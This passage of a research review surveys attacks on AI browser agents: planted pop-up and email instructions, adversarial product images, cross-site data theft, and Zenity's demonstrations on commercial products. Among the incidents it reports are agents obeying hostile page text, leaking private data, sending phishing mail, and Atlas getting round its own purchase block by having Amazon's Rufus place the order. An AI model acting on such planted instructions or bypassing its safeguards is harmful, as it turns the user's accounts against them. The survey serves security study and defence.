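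Ersoy and colleagues found a lower rate: agents succumbed 41% of the time on average when a site had a single dark pattern. They built four websites with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off, and tested six agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents that were best at the tasks were also the most susceptible. This may be partly because an agent has to reach the checkout before a warranty in the basket can cost the user anything. The most effective warnings were step-by-step instructions for avoiding one particular pattern, but even these reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

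### How words on a page become a click

A dark pattern makes one choice easier or more attractive than another. A planted instruction can introduce a task that the user never mentioned, and it reaches the agent by the same route as everything else on the page. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, set out this route for SeeAct, a widely used research agent that works in two stages:

$$y_n=\pi_1(q,H_n,x_n),\qquad a_{n+1}=\pi_2(q,H_n,x_n,y_n,e_n).$$

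Here *q* is the user's request, *H* the list of earlier actions, *x* the current screenshot and *e* the DOM. The first stage produces *y*, a sentence describing the next step, and the second, grounding, turns *y* into the action *a*.

A seller's listing for a kettle might say that buyers must first register on another site. This notice appears as pixels in a screenshot, or as text if the agent reads the DOM or the accessibility tree (the shortened version of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers). When the model writes the next step towards buying a kettle, *y* may become "open the registration page", because registering is a believable step in a purchase. If so, grounding finds the link and the browser opens it. On the next turn, *H* lists the registration among the agent's earlier actions, which makes it look like part of the task.

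### Planted pop-ups, messages and emails

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed attacks from the words on the screen to the resulting damage. They wrote 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instructions appeared in pop-up advertisements on the first three sites, and in a chat message or an email on the other two. They were visible on the screen and present in the page's HTML. A person would easily notice most of the instructions, but the researchers assume that the user has delegated the task and is not watching. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works.

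The planted tasks included deleting files, sending messages, and finding and uploading a file of bank details. Cao and colleagues counted a case as attempted if the agent began the malicious task, and as completed if the agent finished it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

Two of the eight agents were computer-use agents, which can control files and programs as well as the browser. The other six could use only the browser. The table gives the attempted rate followed by the completed rate, in per cent, for five of the eight.

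| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
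| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |

The remaining browser agents used GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. All six browser agents attempted at least 94.7% of the attacks delivered by pop-up. When an attempted attack failed, it was usually because the agent lacked the skill to finish it. GPT-4o, for instance, attempted 94.7% of the attacks on the BBC pages and completed 49.1%, whereas the newer GPT-5 completed 96.5%. Better models may therefore complete more of the attacks they attempt. An unfinished attack can also do damage, for example if the agent uploads a private file but fails to delete the original.

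The two groups ran on different test cases, and Anthropic had added its own protections to the computer-use agents, while the browser agents had none. The results therefore don't show that computer-use agents are safer. The difference between the groups was also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks on Amazon as a computer-use agent than as a browser agent, but more than twice as many on Messenger.

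Agents are most likely to follow a planted instruction when it resembles the user's task. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the attacks when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying to emails normally involves finding requests in the inbox and sending something in response. The two computer-use agents identified fewer than 16% of the email attacks as attacks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about two-thirds of those on the BBC and Booking.com pages.

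Resemblance to the task cannot be the whole explanation. On the BBC pages, the user also wanted only a summary, yet the browser agents tried to carry out nearly every attack. Those attacks came in pop-ups, and the page sent the agent back to the real site once the agent had dealt with them. The agents may have treated the instruction as an obstacle to clear before summarising the news. The high rates for obstruction in DECEPTICON fit this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

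Cao and colleagues also added a written warning to the system prompt. The warning lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in both this benchmark and DECEPTICON, so neither study measures how models released in 2026 respond to such pages.

### An attacker confined to one advertisement

The pop-ups in VPI-Bench were conspicuous. Dai and colleagues studied a merchant or advertiser who controls only one picture on an otherwise honest page, and who wants the picture to look normal. If *M* equals 1 inside the advertiser's space and 0 elsewhere, the agent receives the screenshot

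$$\hat{x}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p,$$

where *p* is the new picture and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. MIRAGE, the attack they designed, searches for *p* much as Pintore and colleagues searched for changes to an invoice. The aim here is to make the attacker's sentence, such as an instruction to click a certain button, the model's most likely next step. An image generator redraws the original advertisement in small steps, and the attack nudges each step in the direction that makes the sentence more likely. It makes further changes in the darkest pixels, where people are less likely to notice them. No written command appears in the picture.

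Dai and colleagues explain the effect through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. The weights add up to one, so a small region that receives a very large share leaves little for the rest of the page.

The MIRAGE tests used recorded screenshots from 137 websites and covered 163 tasks. The attacker controlled an area about 300 pixels square. SeeAct, which plans and acts in two stages, ran with four small open models, and each stage was measured separately. The attacker's sentence became the agent's plan in 95.0 to 98.3% of cases, and the agent chose the attacker's action and element in 70.2 to 97.2%. OpenClaw, a newer agent framework that plans and acts in one stage, chose the attacker's action in 98.5% of cases. Because the pages were recordings, a successful attack ended when the agent chose a click, and no purchase or leak followed. The success rates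 are therefore more comparable to VPI-Bench's attempted rates than to its completed ones.

Plain written instructions in the same space were much less effective, changing SeeAct's plan in 16.0 to 22.7% of cases and its click in 3.7 to 16.0%. Dai and colleagues also tested a version of EIA (environmental injection attack), which Liao, Mo and colleagues had designed to make web agents leak private data. This version changed the click in at most 5.5% of cases, but it left out the part of EIA that alters the DOM, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original attack works.

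Written instructions were also far less effective in MIRAGE than on the pop-up sites in VPI-Bench. The models in MIRAGE are smaller and may read small text less well. MIRAGE put the words only in an image, whereas VPI-Bench also put them in the HTML. An agent can also ignore an advertisement more easily than a pop-up that covers the page. The studies do not show which of these differences matters most.

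Grounding errors can disrupt attacks as well as users' tasks. Dai and colleagues rebuilt WebInject, an earlier attack that changes pixels across the whole screenshot. With Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the attack changed the agent's plan in 81.6% of cases, but the agent picked the attacker's button in only 17.2%. Counting every changed plan as a success would therefore overstate the attack's success rate nearly fivefold.

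To use MIRAGE, an attacker needs the model's weights and must know or guess what the user will ask, because the calculation includes the agent's prompt. Computing one picture took about an hour. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Dai and colleagues did not show that a picture made for one model works on another, or on any commercial model. In a test of how natural the pictures look, 30 people compared a MIRAGE page with a page showing another attack and chose the one that seemed malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that MIRAGE looks more natural than the other attacks, but not that a user would miss it on a page viewed alone.

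### Users who ask for harm

The attacks described so far come from web pages, but other studies examine malicious users. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models refuse less reliably when operating a browser than when chatting.

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful requests in two forms, one for a chatbot and one for a browser agent. For example, the chatbot might be asked to write an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the agent to write that email in a webmail page and address it to a named person. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as an agent. The change depended heavily on the model, and agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%.

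Kumar and colleagues then tested two possible causes, the long inputs agents receive and the tools they have. Putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request made only Gemini 1.5 noticeably more compliant. Giving the models tools without a browser made little difference. Neither feature alone accounts for the change, and the researchers suspect that refusal training has too few examples of agents at work. Some agents wrote that they could not help and then carried on with the task.

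In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested more of the design separately by starting with GPT-4o as a chatbot and adding the parts of an agent one at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times at each stage. The chatbot refused outright in all 30 runs. When they repeated the user's goal in the system prompt, it refused outright in 28. Adding a list of possible browser actions and having the model choose them one by one reduced this to 22. When the model planned all its actions in advance, it refused outright in 25, perhaps because a complete plan makes the purpose of the steps easier to recognise. Adding the page contents and the history of earlier actions reduced outright refusals to 16.

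The full agent completed the harmful task in 10 of the 30 runs. It normally rephrased the user's request before starting, which can make a harmful goal sound milder. Without this step, outright refusals rose to 20, but the number of completed tasks did not change.

These experiments used imitation websites. On real ones, the agent refused outright in only 3 runs, but it completed the harmful task in only 1 because it struggled with the more complicated pages. Lack of skill also prevented much of the harm from GPT-4o in VPI-Bench. The samples are tiny, and a difference of two runs could easily be chance, so the order of the causes is uncertain. The evidence for an overall fall in refusals is stronger. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 90.5% of harmful requests as a chat model and 70.2% as an agent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 78.0% and 57.8%. In their tests, refusals dropped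 sharply as soon as the agent took its first action.

Better refusal training would help against malicious users and against pages that ask for something plainly harmful. It would help less against an advertisement that makes an agent press "Add to cart", because the action is harmless in itself and the agent can recognise the problem only by comparing the action with what the user wanted.

### Text-only and screenshot agents

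Kumar and colleagues' agents read the accessibility tree and saw no screenshots, so the loss of refusals does not depend on images. Ersoy and colleagues tested the same agents with and without vision, and found that most completed fewer tasks and fell for more dark patterns with vision on.

*Render Before Reading* found that models favoured an instruction in text over a conflicting one in an image, but it tested a different kind of influence. Many dark patterns work through colour, size and position, and an agent that receives only text misses much of that. A written command is equally explicit as text or in an image.

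The choice of input also determines which attacks can reach the agent. A text-only agent never receives the altered pixels of a MIRAGE advertisement, and hidden DOM elements don't appear in the input of a screenshot agent. Many agents, including SeeAct, use both kinds of input, so an attacker can target whichever is easier to exploit.

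## Altered images that change what a web agent sees and clicks

The MIRAGE advertisements redirected agents with a picture that contained no written command, but the attacker needed the weights of the agent's model. The weights of most commercial models are not public, so an attacker has to compute the altered picture on another model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the agent's model.

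### How small changes add up

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, which usually run from 0 to 255. An adversarial perturbation δ adds a little to some of these numbers and subtracts a little from others, within the same kind of limit ε that Pintore and colleagues set for invoice pages:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

Most of the experiments below set ε at about 16 steps out of 255. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once.

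A simplified model shows why this is enough. Suppose a model scores a kettle by a weighted sum of the numbers in its picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture 300 pixels square has 270,000 numbers. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, an attacker who moves each number by 16/255 in the direction of its weight raises the score by

$$270{,}000\times 0.001\times\tfrac{16}{255}\approx 17.$$

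Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. A real VLM behaves roughly like a weighted sum only for very small changes, so attackers repeat the calculation after every small step, as on the invoice pages. They also trim any change that exceeds the limit.

### Why an attack can transfer

An attacker without the target's weights computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target. The usual surrogates are CLIP models, which pair an image encoder with a text encoder and give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked several CLIP models together by looking for the δ that solves

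$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_j\Big[\cos\big(E_j(x+\delta),T_j(z)\big)-\cos\big(E_j(x+\delta),T_j(z^-)\big)\Big].$$

Here *x* is the original picture, and *E*<sub>j</sub> and *T*<sub>j</sub> are the image and text encoders of the *j*-th CLIP model. The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. If the picture shows a silver kettle, *z* might be "a red kettle" and *z*<sup>−</sup> "a silver kettle", so the change makes the picture's encoding more like that of the false description and less like that of the true one.

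The attack can work on a different model because models trained on similar pictures and captions learn to represent them similarly. A perturbation computed on one encoder also exploits that encoder's peculiarities, which other models do not share. Combining several encoders favours changes that affect them all. Wu and colleagues' full method got GPT-4V to give the intended false description 71% of the time, whereas attacks on any one of the encoders succeeded 9 to 31% of the time.

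Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for this shared structure directly. They passed 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two open VLMs, and measured how much the models overlapped in which photographs they represented as similar. For some pairs of models, the overlap was greater a few layers before the end of the encoder than at the final layer, the only one that most earlier attacks had used. Their method, O-Attack, uses several late layers. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also criticises earlier attacks for matching a single summary of the whole picture and neglecting its individual patches.

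O-Attack sends no queries to the target model while computing the perturbation. Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each to resemble a different target picture, and asked VLMs to describe the results. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the description above 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to the description of the target picture. The average success rate on ten recent commercial models was 77.1%. On GPT-5.4 it was 77.2%, compared with 29.1% for an older attack that used the same surrogates. Tighter limits reduced the average success rate on six of the models from 81.4% at 16 steps to 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8.

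The altered photographs also misled models that had to answer specific questions, reducing average accuracy across six models from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. If the error arises when the model first encodes the picture, later reasoning may build on that error.

These results look much worse for closed models than those of *One Pic is All it Takes*, where altered document pages failed on every model the attacker had not used. But the attacks had different goals. O-Attack only has to change the general meaning of a photograph, while the document attack had to get its page retrieved by a search and then produce a particular answer.

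### One altered picture on a page

VisualWebArena-Adv, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a benchmark that tests attacks on web agents using imitations of a classified-advertising site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who alters one of their own pictures, which fills less than 5% of the agent's screenshot. In each of the 200 tasks, the attacker tries either to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour, or to make it take an action, such as adding the item to the cart. Each run starts on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never sees it.

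Many agents of the time used a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model. An attacker who has the captioner's weights can make it write a command instead of a description by altering only the image's pixels. The main model then receives the command as text.

The first version of the study, from 2024, reported that this attack succeeded 75% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4V. Without the captioner, the attacker had to rely on transfer from CLIP, and the success rate was 21%, or 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions. The version published in 2025 reports a highest success rate of 67%, again for GPT-4V with the open captioner.

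The newer GPT-4o was harder to mislead. In the published version, the attack success rates against it were 31% with the open captioner, 19% with its own captions and 10% with no captions. The open captioner included the attacker's text in 92% of its captions, so GPT-4o must have usually ignored that text. Captions increase the risk even when the main model writes them, probably because it then processes each picture separately rather than as a small part of a screenshot.

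### Following an attack through the agent

The published version adds a method, Agent Robustness Evaluation, for finding where an attack gains or loses strength. It draws the agent as a graph in which each component is a node and each arrow, or edge, carries one component's output to the next. Every edge *e* has a weight

$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big],$$

where *c* is the output that passes along the edge and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the distribution of such outputs under attack. AdvIn(*c*) is 1 if a later component that followed *c* completely would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. The weight is therefore the highest success rate that the attack could still reach if the attacker interfered with nothing further along.

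A hypothetical shopping agent with three components shows how this works. The first two steps use the numbers in Wu and colleagues' own example.

1. The captioner describes the attacker's kettle in 100 runs, and 80 of the captions contain a command to buy it. The edge to the main model has a weight of 0.8.
2. The main model obeys half of those captions and chooses the attacker's kettle in 40 runs. The edge to the evaluator, a model that checks the finished attempt, has a weight of 0.4.
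3. The evaluator approves 15 of the 40 bad choices and rejects 25. After each rejection, the agent tries again, and 5 of these second attempts also go wrong. The attack succeeds in 20 runs, a final rate of 0.2.

Suppose the evaluator also reads the planted caption, approves 34 of the 40 bad choices, and rejects 10 good ones with advice to buy the attacker's kettle. If 9 of the 16 second attempts that follow these rejections go wrong, the attack succeeds in 43 runs, compared with 40 without an evaluator.

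Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o and the open captioner. They tested adding an evaluator that allowed a second attempt, and adding a tree search in which the main model proposed several actions and a scoring model helped select one. The attack succeeded 31% of the time without either.

| Components that received the planted caption | With an evaluator | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
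| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Evaluator or scoring model only | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

The paper reports the gains over 31% as relative increases of 15% and 20%, although the rounded rates in the table imply 16% and 23%. On 200 tasks, the gains amount to about 10 and 14 extra successes, so chance may account for some of the difference. The first row is also a best case, because the researchers gave the evaluator a clean caption while the main model read the planted one. In an ordinary agent, both would probably read the same caption. An added check is more likely to help if it gets its information about the page from a separate source.

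Edge weights also show the limits of a defence. When GPT-4o captioned every picture separately and overrode any text that disagreed, the attack on the open captioner almost stopped working. However, the CLIP attack had already planted false content in 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so an attacker who switched to it could succeed up to 38% of the time.

### From the picture to the browser's click

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's product. For grounding, software in the agents they tested finds the clickable elements on the page, gives each a label such as a number, and passes the list to the model with the screenshot. The model explains its choice and ends with a command such as "Click [21]". The software discards the explanation and looks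 up 21 in the list, and the browser clicks the matching element.

An altered picture can influence the model and still fail to produce the right click. It may change the explanation but leave the command as it was. It may also make the model write 21 when a new page layout has given that number to another seller's kettle. Han and colleagues designed an attack called WebMirage, which is separate from MIRAGE, to deal with both problems. It looks for the change that solves

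$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,z}\Big[L\big(I(v+\delta,k,z),\,q_k,\,y_k\big)\Big].$$

Here *v* is the seller's picture, *k* its position on the page, *z* the competing pictures and *I* the resulting screenshot. The prompt *q*<sub>k</sub> contains the list of candidates, and *y*<sub>k</sub> is the command with the label of the seller's product in that layout. Because the attack averages over many layouts, the altered picture must favour the product itself rather than a fixed number. The loss *L* counts only the parts of the model's reply that affect the click, a restriction that raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

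The tests covered 2,250 tasks with six open models. Two agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, ran on 13 public websites, where the researchers replaced one picture in their own browser and uploaded nothing. Two versions of a VisualWebArena agent ran on an imitation shop. Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the agent, when not attacked, correctly chose a product other than the attacker's, so every successful attack changed the agent's choice. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the browser clicked the attacker's product, on page layouts used to compute the attack.

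| Agent | WebMirage | Chameleon | Wu and colleagues' attack | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| WebVoyager | 85.4 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| VisualWebArena, candidates as text | 96.2 | 18.4 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| VisualWebArena, candidates marked on screenshot | 95.8 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

Chameleon is an earlier pixel attack, and EIA plants readable instructions in the page's text. Han and colleagues had to adapt all three competing attacks, which may explain part of the gap. Chameleon, for example, originally made an agent open a fixed web address, which stays the same when a page changes. In this comparison, it had to make the agent click a fixed label, and labels change with the page.

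Once SeeAct had clicked the attacker's product, it reached the attacker's final outcome, such as a purchase or booking, in 86.9% of the tasks. Most failures after the click were caused by a login page, a pop-up or a loading error. The agent deviated from the attacker's choice in only 9.4% of those failures.

### Conditions for a real attack

WebMirage requires the model's weights, the agent's code and a general idea of the site's layout and its users' typical goals. The attacker does not need the user's exact request, since rewording the requests lowered the average success rate only from 94.1% to 89.8%. The weights are harder to do without, because images made for one model worked on closely related models 81.2 to 93.5% of the time but on unrelated models only 4.5 to 23.8% of the time.

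An image altered to attack one model also shifts unrelated models towards the attacker's command, though usually too little to change the click. When Han and colleagues tried images made for Phi-3 Vision on LLaVA-1.5, their figures imply that the average probability of each token in the command rose from about 28% to 41%. The attack produced the intended click 4.5% of the time.

Nie and colleagues achieved much better transfer, but they only asked the models to describe whole photographs, not to act on web pages. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a closed model, as an agent acting on screenshots without captions, and the attack success rate was 10%. They used an older and probably weaker transfer attack, so 10% may be too low for a current attacker. The 77.1% for O-Attack is probably too high for an attack on a web agent, because a product picture on a page is smaller and has text beside it.

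WebMirage succeeded more often when the altered picture took up more of the screenshot, with average success rates of 97.4% when it filled 10%, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. Wu and colleagues found that the CLIP attack also worked better on larger pictures, and when no text described the original item. With a picture a quarter as wide as the screenshot, adding such text reduced the success rate from 45% to 22%. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2024) found that image attacks lowered VLMs' performance on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, by only 8.1%. However, a seller can also rewrite the text of their own listing, and *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports that attacks that change image and text together transfer to closed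 models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

Websites often resize and compress uploaded pictures, but this gives limited protection. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the size at which GPT-4V received an altered picture made little difference to the CLIP attack. JPEG compression reduced the average attack success rate in Han and colleagues' tests from 91.9% to 75.2%, and a slight blur reduced it to 82.5%. An attacker who allowed for compression when computing the picture might see a smaller drop.

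Layout changes weakened WebMirage only slightly in most tests. On layouts not used to compute the attack, its success rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and type of site. In a stricter test on shopping pages, which changed both the picture's position and its competitors, the average success rate was 80.0%.

Newer models are less well tested. The six models Han and colleagues tested all date from early 2025 or before, and the study excluded agents that give screen coordinates instead of choosing from a list. An attack on one of those agents would have to move the predicted position onto the seller's picture. Nie and colleagues showed that recent closed models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, can still misread an altered photograph, but the models did not have to choose a product or click on anything.

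## What a misled browser agent can reach

An altered picture of a kettle can make an agent buy the wrong one. If the same browser is logged in to the user's email, bank and workplace, an attacker who misleads the agent may be able to do far more harm. The damage therefore depends on the agent's authority (the accounts, files and actions open to it) as well as on how easily a page can mislead it.

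Most browser agents inherit their authority from the user. After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to identify the user. An agent in the same browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its clicks as the user's. Some agents can reach more than websites. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) studies agents with access to the user's Chrome profile, including stored usernames and passwords. In *PleaseFix*, a talk on browser agents, Bargury (2026) describes how access also varies by product. Perplexity's Comet gives access to the user's files, the agents in Chrome and Edge can contact programs running on the user's computer, and Anthropic's Claude extension can run scripts on any website. Bargury calls these design choices, not vulnerabilities.

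### How an agent carries data between sites

Browsers have had a same-origin policy since 1995. It lets a user keep an untrustworthy site open in one tab and a bank in another, because scripts on the first site cannot read the bank's page or its cookies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page *w* as

$$o(w)=\big(\mathrm{scheme}(w),\ \mathrm{host}(w),\ \mathrm{port}(w)\big).$$

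The scheme is the protocol (such as http or https), the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies the service on the server. A script on page *w*<sub>k</sub> may read data from page *w*<sub>s</sub> only if *o*(*w*<sub>k</sub>) = *o*(*w*<sub>s</sub>). All three parts must match, so the http and https versions of one page have different origins. The policy also covers a page loaded in a frame inside another page, as many advertisements are.

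The rule restricts scripts but not people. A user can copy an account number from their bank's page and paste it into a form on another site, because browsers treat this as a deliberate act. An agent can make the same transfer without the user's knowledge. Suppose the user asks it to check a delivery address in an email and then post a question on a forum. The address stays in the agent's history. If a planted instruction on the forum gets the agent to type the address into the comment box, the browser does not block it, because no script has read another site's data. Google acknowledges that a compromised agent with no restrictions on the sites it uses creates "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Site Isolation is Chrome's system for keeping websites apart.

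### Seven browsers compared

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tests how well seven products keep websites separate when an agent is present. The researchers built test websites on separate domains and questioned each agent about them in January and February 2026. The table summarises the results. Those for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, are for Agent Mode, in which the agent can operate pages itself.

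| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
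| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Data theft requires an agent that can both read across sites and write to a page, and the first four products can do both. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains a frame from another site, and the agent reads both parts. A planted instruction then makes the agent enter the summary in a form on the attacker's part of the page, which sends it to the attacker.

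Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed on Atlas that an outer page could steal data from a frame inside it, and that the frame could steal data from the outer page. Theft by the frame is the more realistic threat, because many ordinary pages contain advertisements from strangers, while sensitive sites often block other sites from loading them in a frame. The same access would let an attacker submit forms on another site in the user's name. Claude for Chrome differed in that it could run new scripts inside pages, including in frames from other sites. The researchers showed this by asking it directly, and had no working prompt injection for it.

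The researchers did not try to develop sophisticated injections for any product. In a basic test, they asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete injection attack. The study is therefore stronger evidence of what the agents could reach than of how easily a stranger could take control of them. Its results also don't always show whether an agent was unable to do something or refused to do it, and a better-designed attack might overcome a refusal.

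Brave, Google and Microsoft responded in detail to the findings. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, and Perplexity declined the report. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes similar data theft in products it does not name because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

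### How often the data leaks

Wang and colleagues measured the success rate of such attacks with SOPBench, a benchmark in which the user visits two sites in turn. On the first, such as a bank or an airline, the agent handles private information for the user. On the second, such as a forum or an online form, the user asks for something harmless, but the attacker has planted an instruction to disclose that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. Almost all the pages were imitations, so no real user's data was at risk.

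The researchers had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, and ran each of 50 combinations of sites three times. Their results for Atlas with GPT-5.5 add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked the data in 100 of 150 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 92 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comet's refusal of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injection a few months earlier was therefore a poor guide to its resistance.

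Leaks were most common on imitations of Google Forms, where Atlas disclosed the data in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 on GitHub. The attacker controlled the whole form but only a post or comment on GitHub. People also normally enter personal details in forms, so the request may have looked more like part of the task. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS, an open-source browser, on GPT-5.4. Fixed instructions on an imitation of Reddit succeeded in 3 to 42% of runs, depending on the source of the data. An automated search that rewrote the instructions after each failure raised this to between 31 and 73%. They did not run the search on Atlas or Comet, where success rates might also have risen.

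BrowserOS sometimes moved data between sites with no attacker involved. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary of everything on the page in a text box, the agent copied the framed site's data into the box every time. It never did so when the two sites were separate pages and neither contained a planted instruction. The user may have wanted some of these transfers, but they show that the agent did not distinguish between the two sites.

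### Zenity's demonstrations on commercial products

SOPBench's tests end when private data reaches a text box. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, carried its attacks through to the final damage in demonstrations on products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Its researchers presented more than 20 flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The attacks began with ordinary material such as a calendar invitation, an email or a social media post. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes the outcomes listed in the table.

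| Product | What the misled agent did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Made a user's private code repositories public |
| Claude's browser extension | Sent phishing emails, added files to Google Drive, and logged in to accounts with one-time codes from the user's email |
| Perplexity Comet | Took control of a computer through its local files, and stole every password in a 1Password account |
| Edge with Copilot | Opened a website that ran malware in the background |
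| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted rented servers on Amazon Web Services |

Access to a user's email can give an attacker access to other accounts. Some sites email a one-time code so that a stolen password is not enough to log in, but an attacker who controls an agent that can read the user's email can get the code too. Password managers have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) explains that Zenity found no flaw in the password manager itself. The attacker exploited the permission the user had already given the agent to work with it.

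In the most publicised demonstration, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The user was logged in to WhatsApp in the browser, and the page behind the link led Atlas to message every contact. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* adds that the message invited the recipients to sign up too, so the attack could spread. The attack did not break WhatsApp's encryption or exploit any flaw in WhatsApp.

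Google fixed all the flaws Zenity reported and, according to SC Media, was the only one of the five companies to do so. The other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not consider them worth fixing, or already knew of them. Perplexity had already fixed the flaw that exposed local files when Zenity made it public in March. OpenAI, which received Zenity's findings in January, said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. The Indian Express article *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* quotes OpenAI as saying that it would retire Atlas on 9 August and that the new protections also covered browsing in the ChatGPT app. The Atlas results therefore no longer describe a current product, although the app that replaced it faces the same kind of pages.

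Press reports differ on which product was safest. The Indian Express and Gulf News relay the researchers' view that Atlas had the strongest protections, while SC Media considers Chrome with Gemini the only one that performed well. Such demonstrations cannot establish which product is safest, because researchers may have spent more effort on one than on another.

### A purchase completed by the shop's own assistant

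Zenity also led Atlas to a logged-in Amazon account, where the agent put a tablet in the basket and added a shipping address. SecurityWeek reports that the address was the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards prevented Atlas from completing the purchase, so Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's built-in shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. According to Gulf News, this required no manipulation of Rufus. SC Media reports instead that Atlas ordered something cheap and persuaded Rufus to exchange it for an Xbox.

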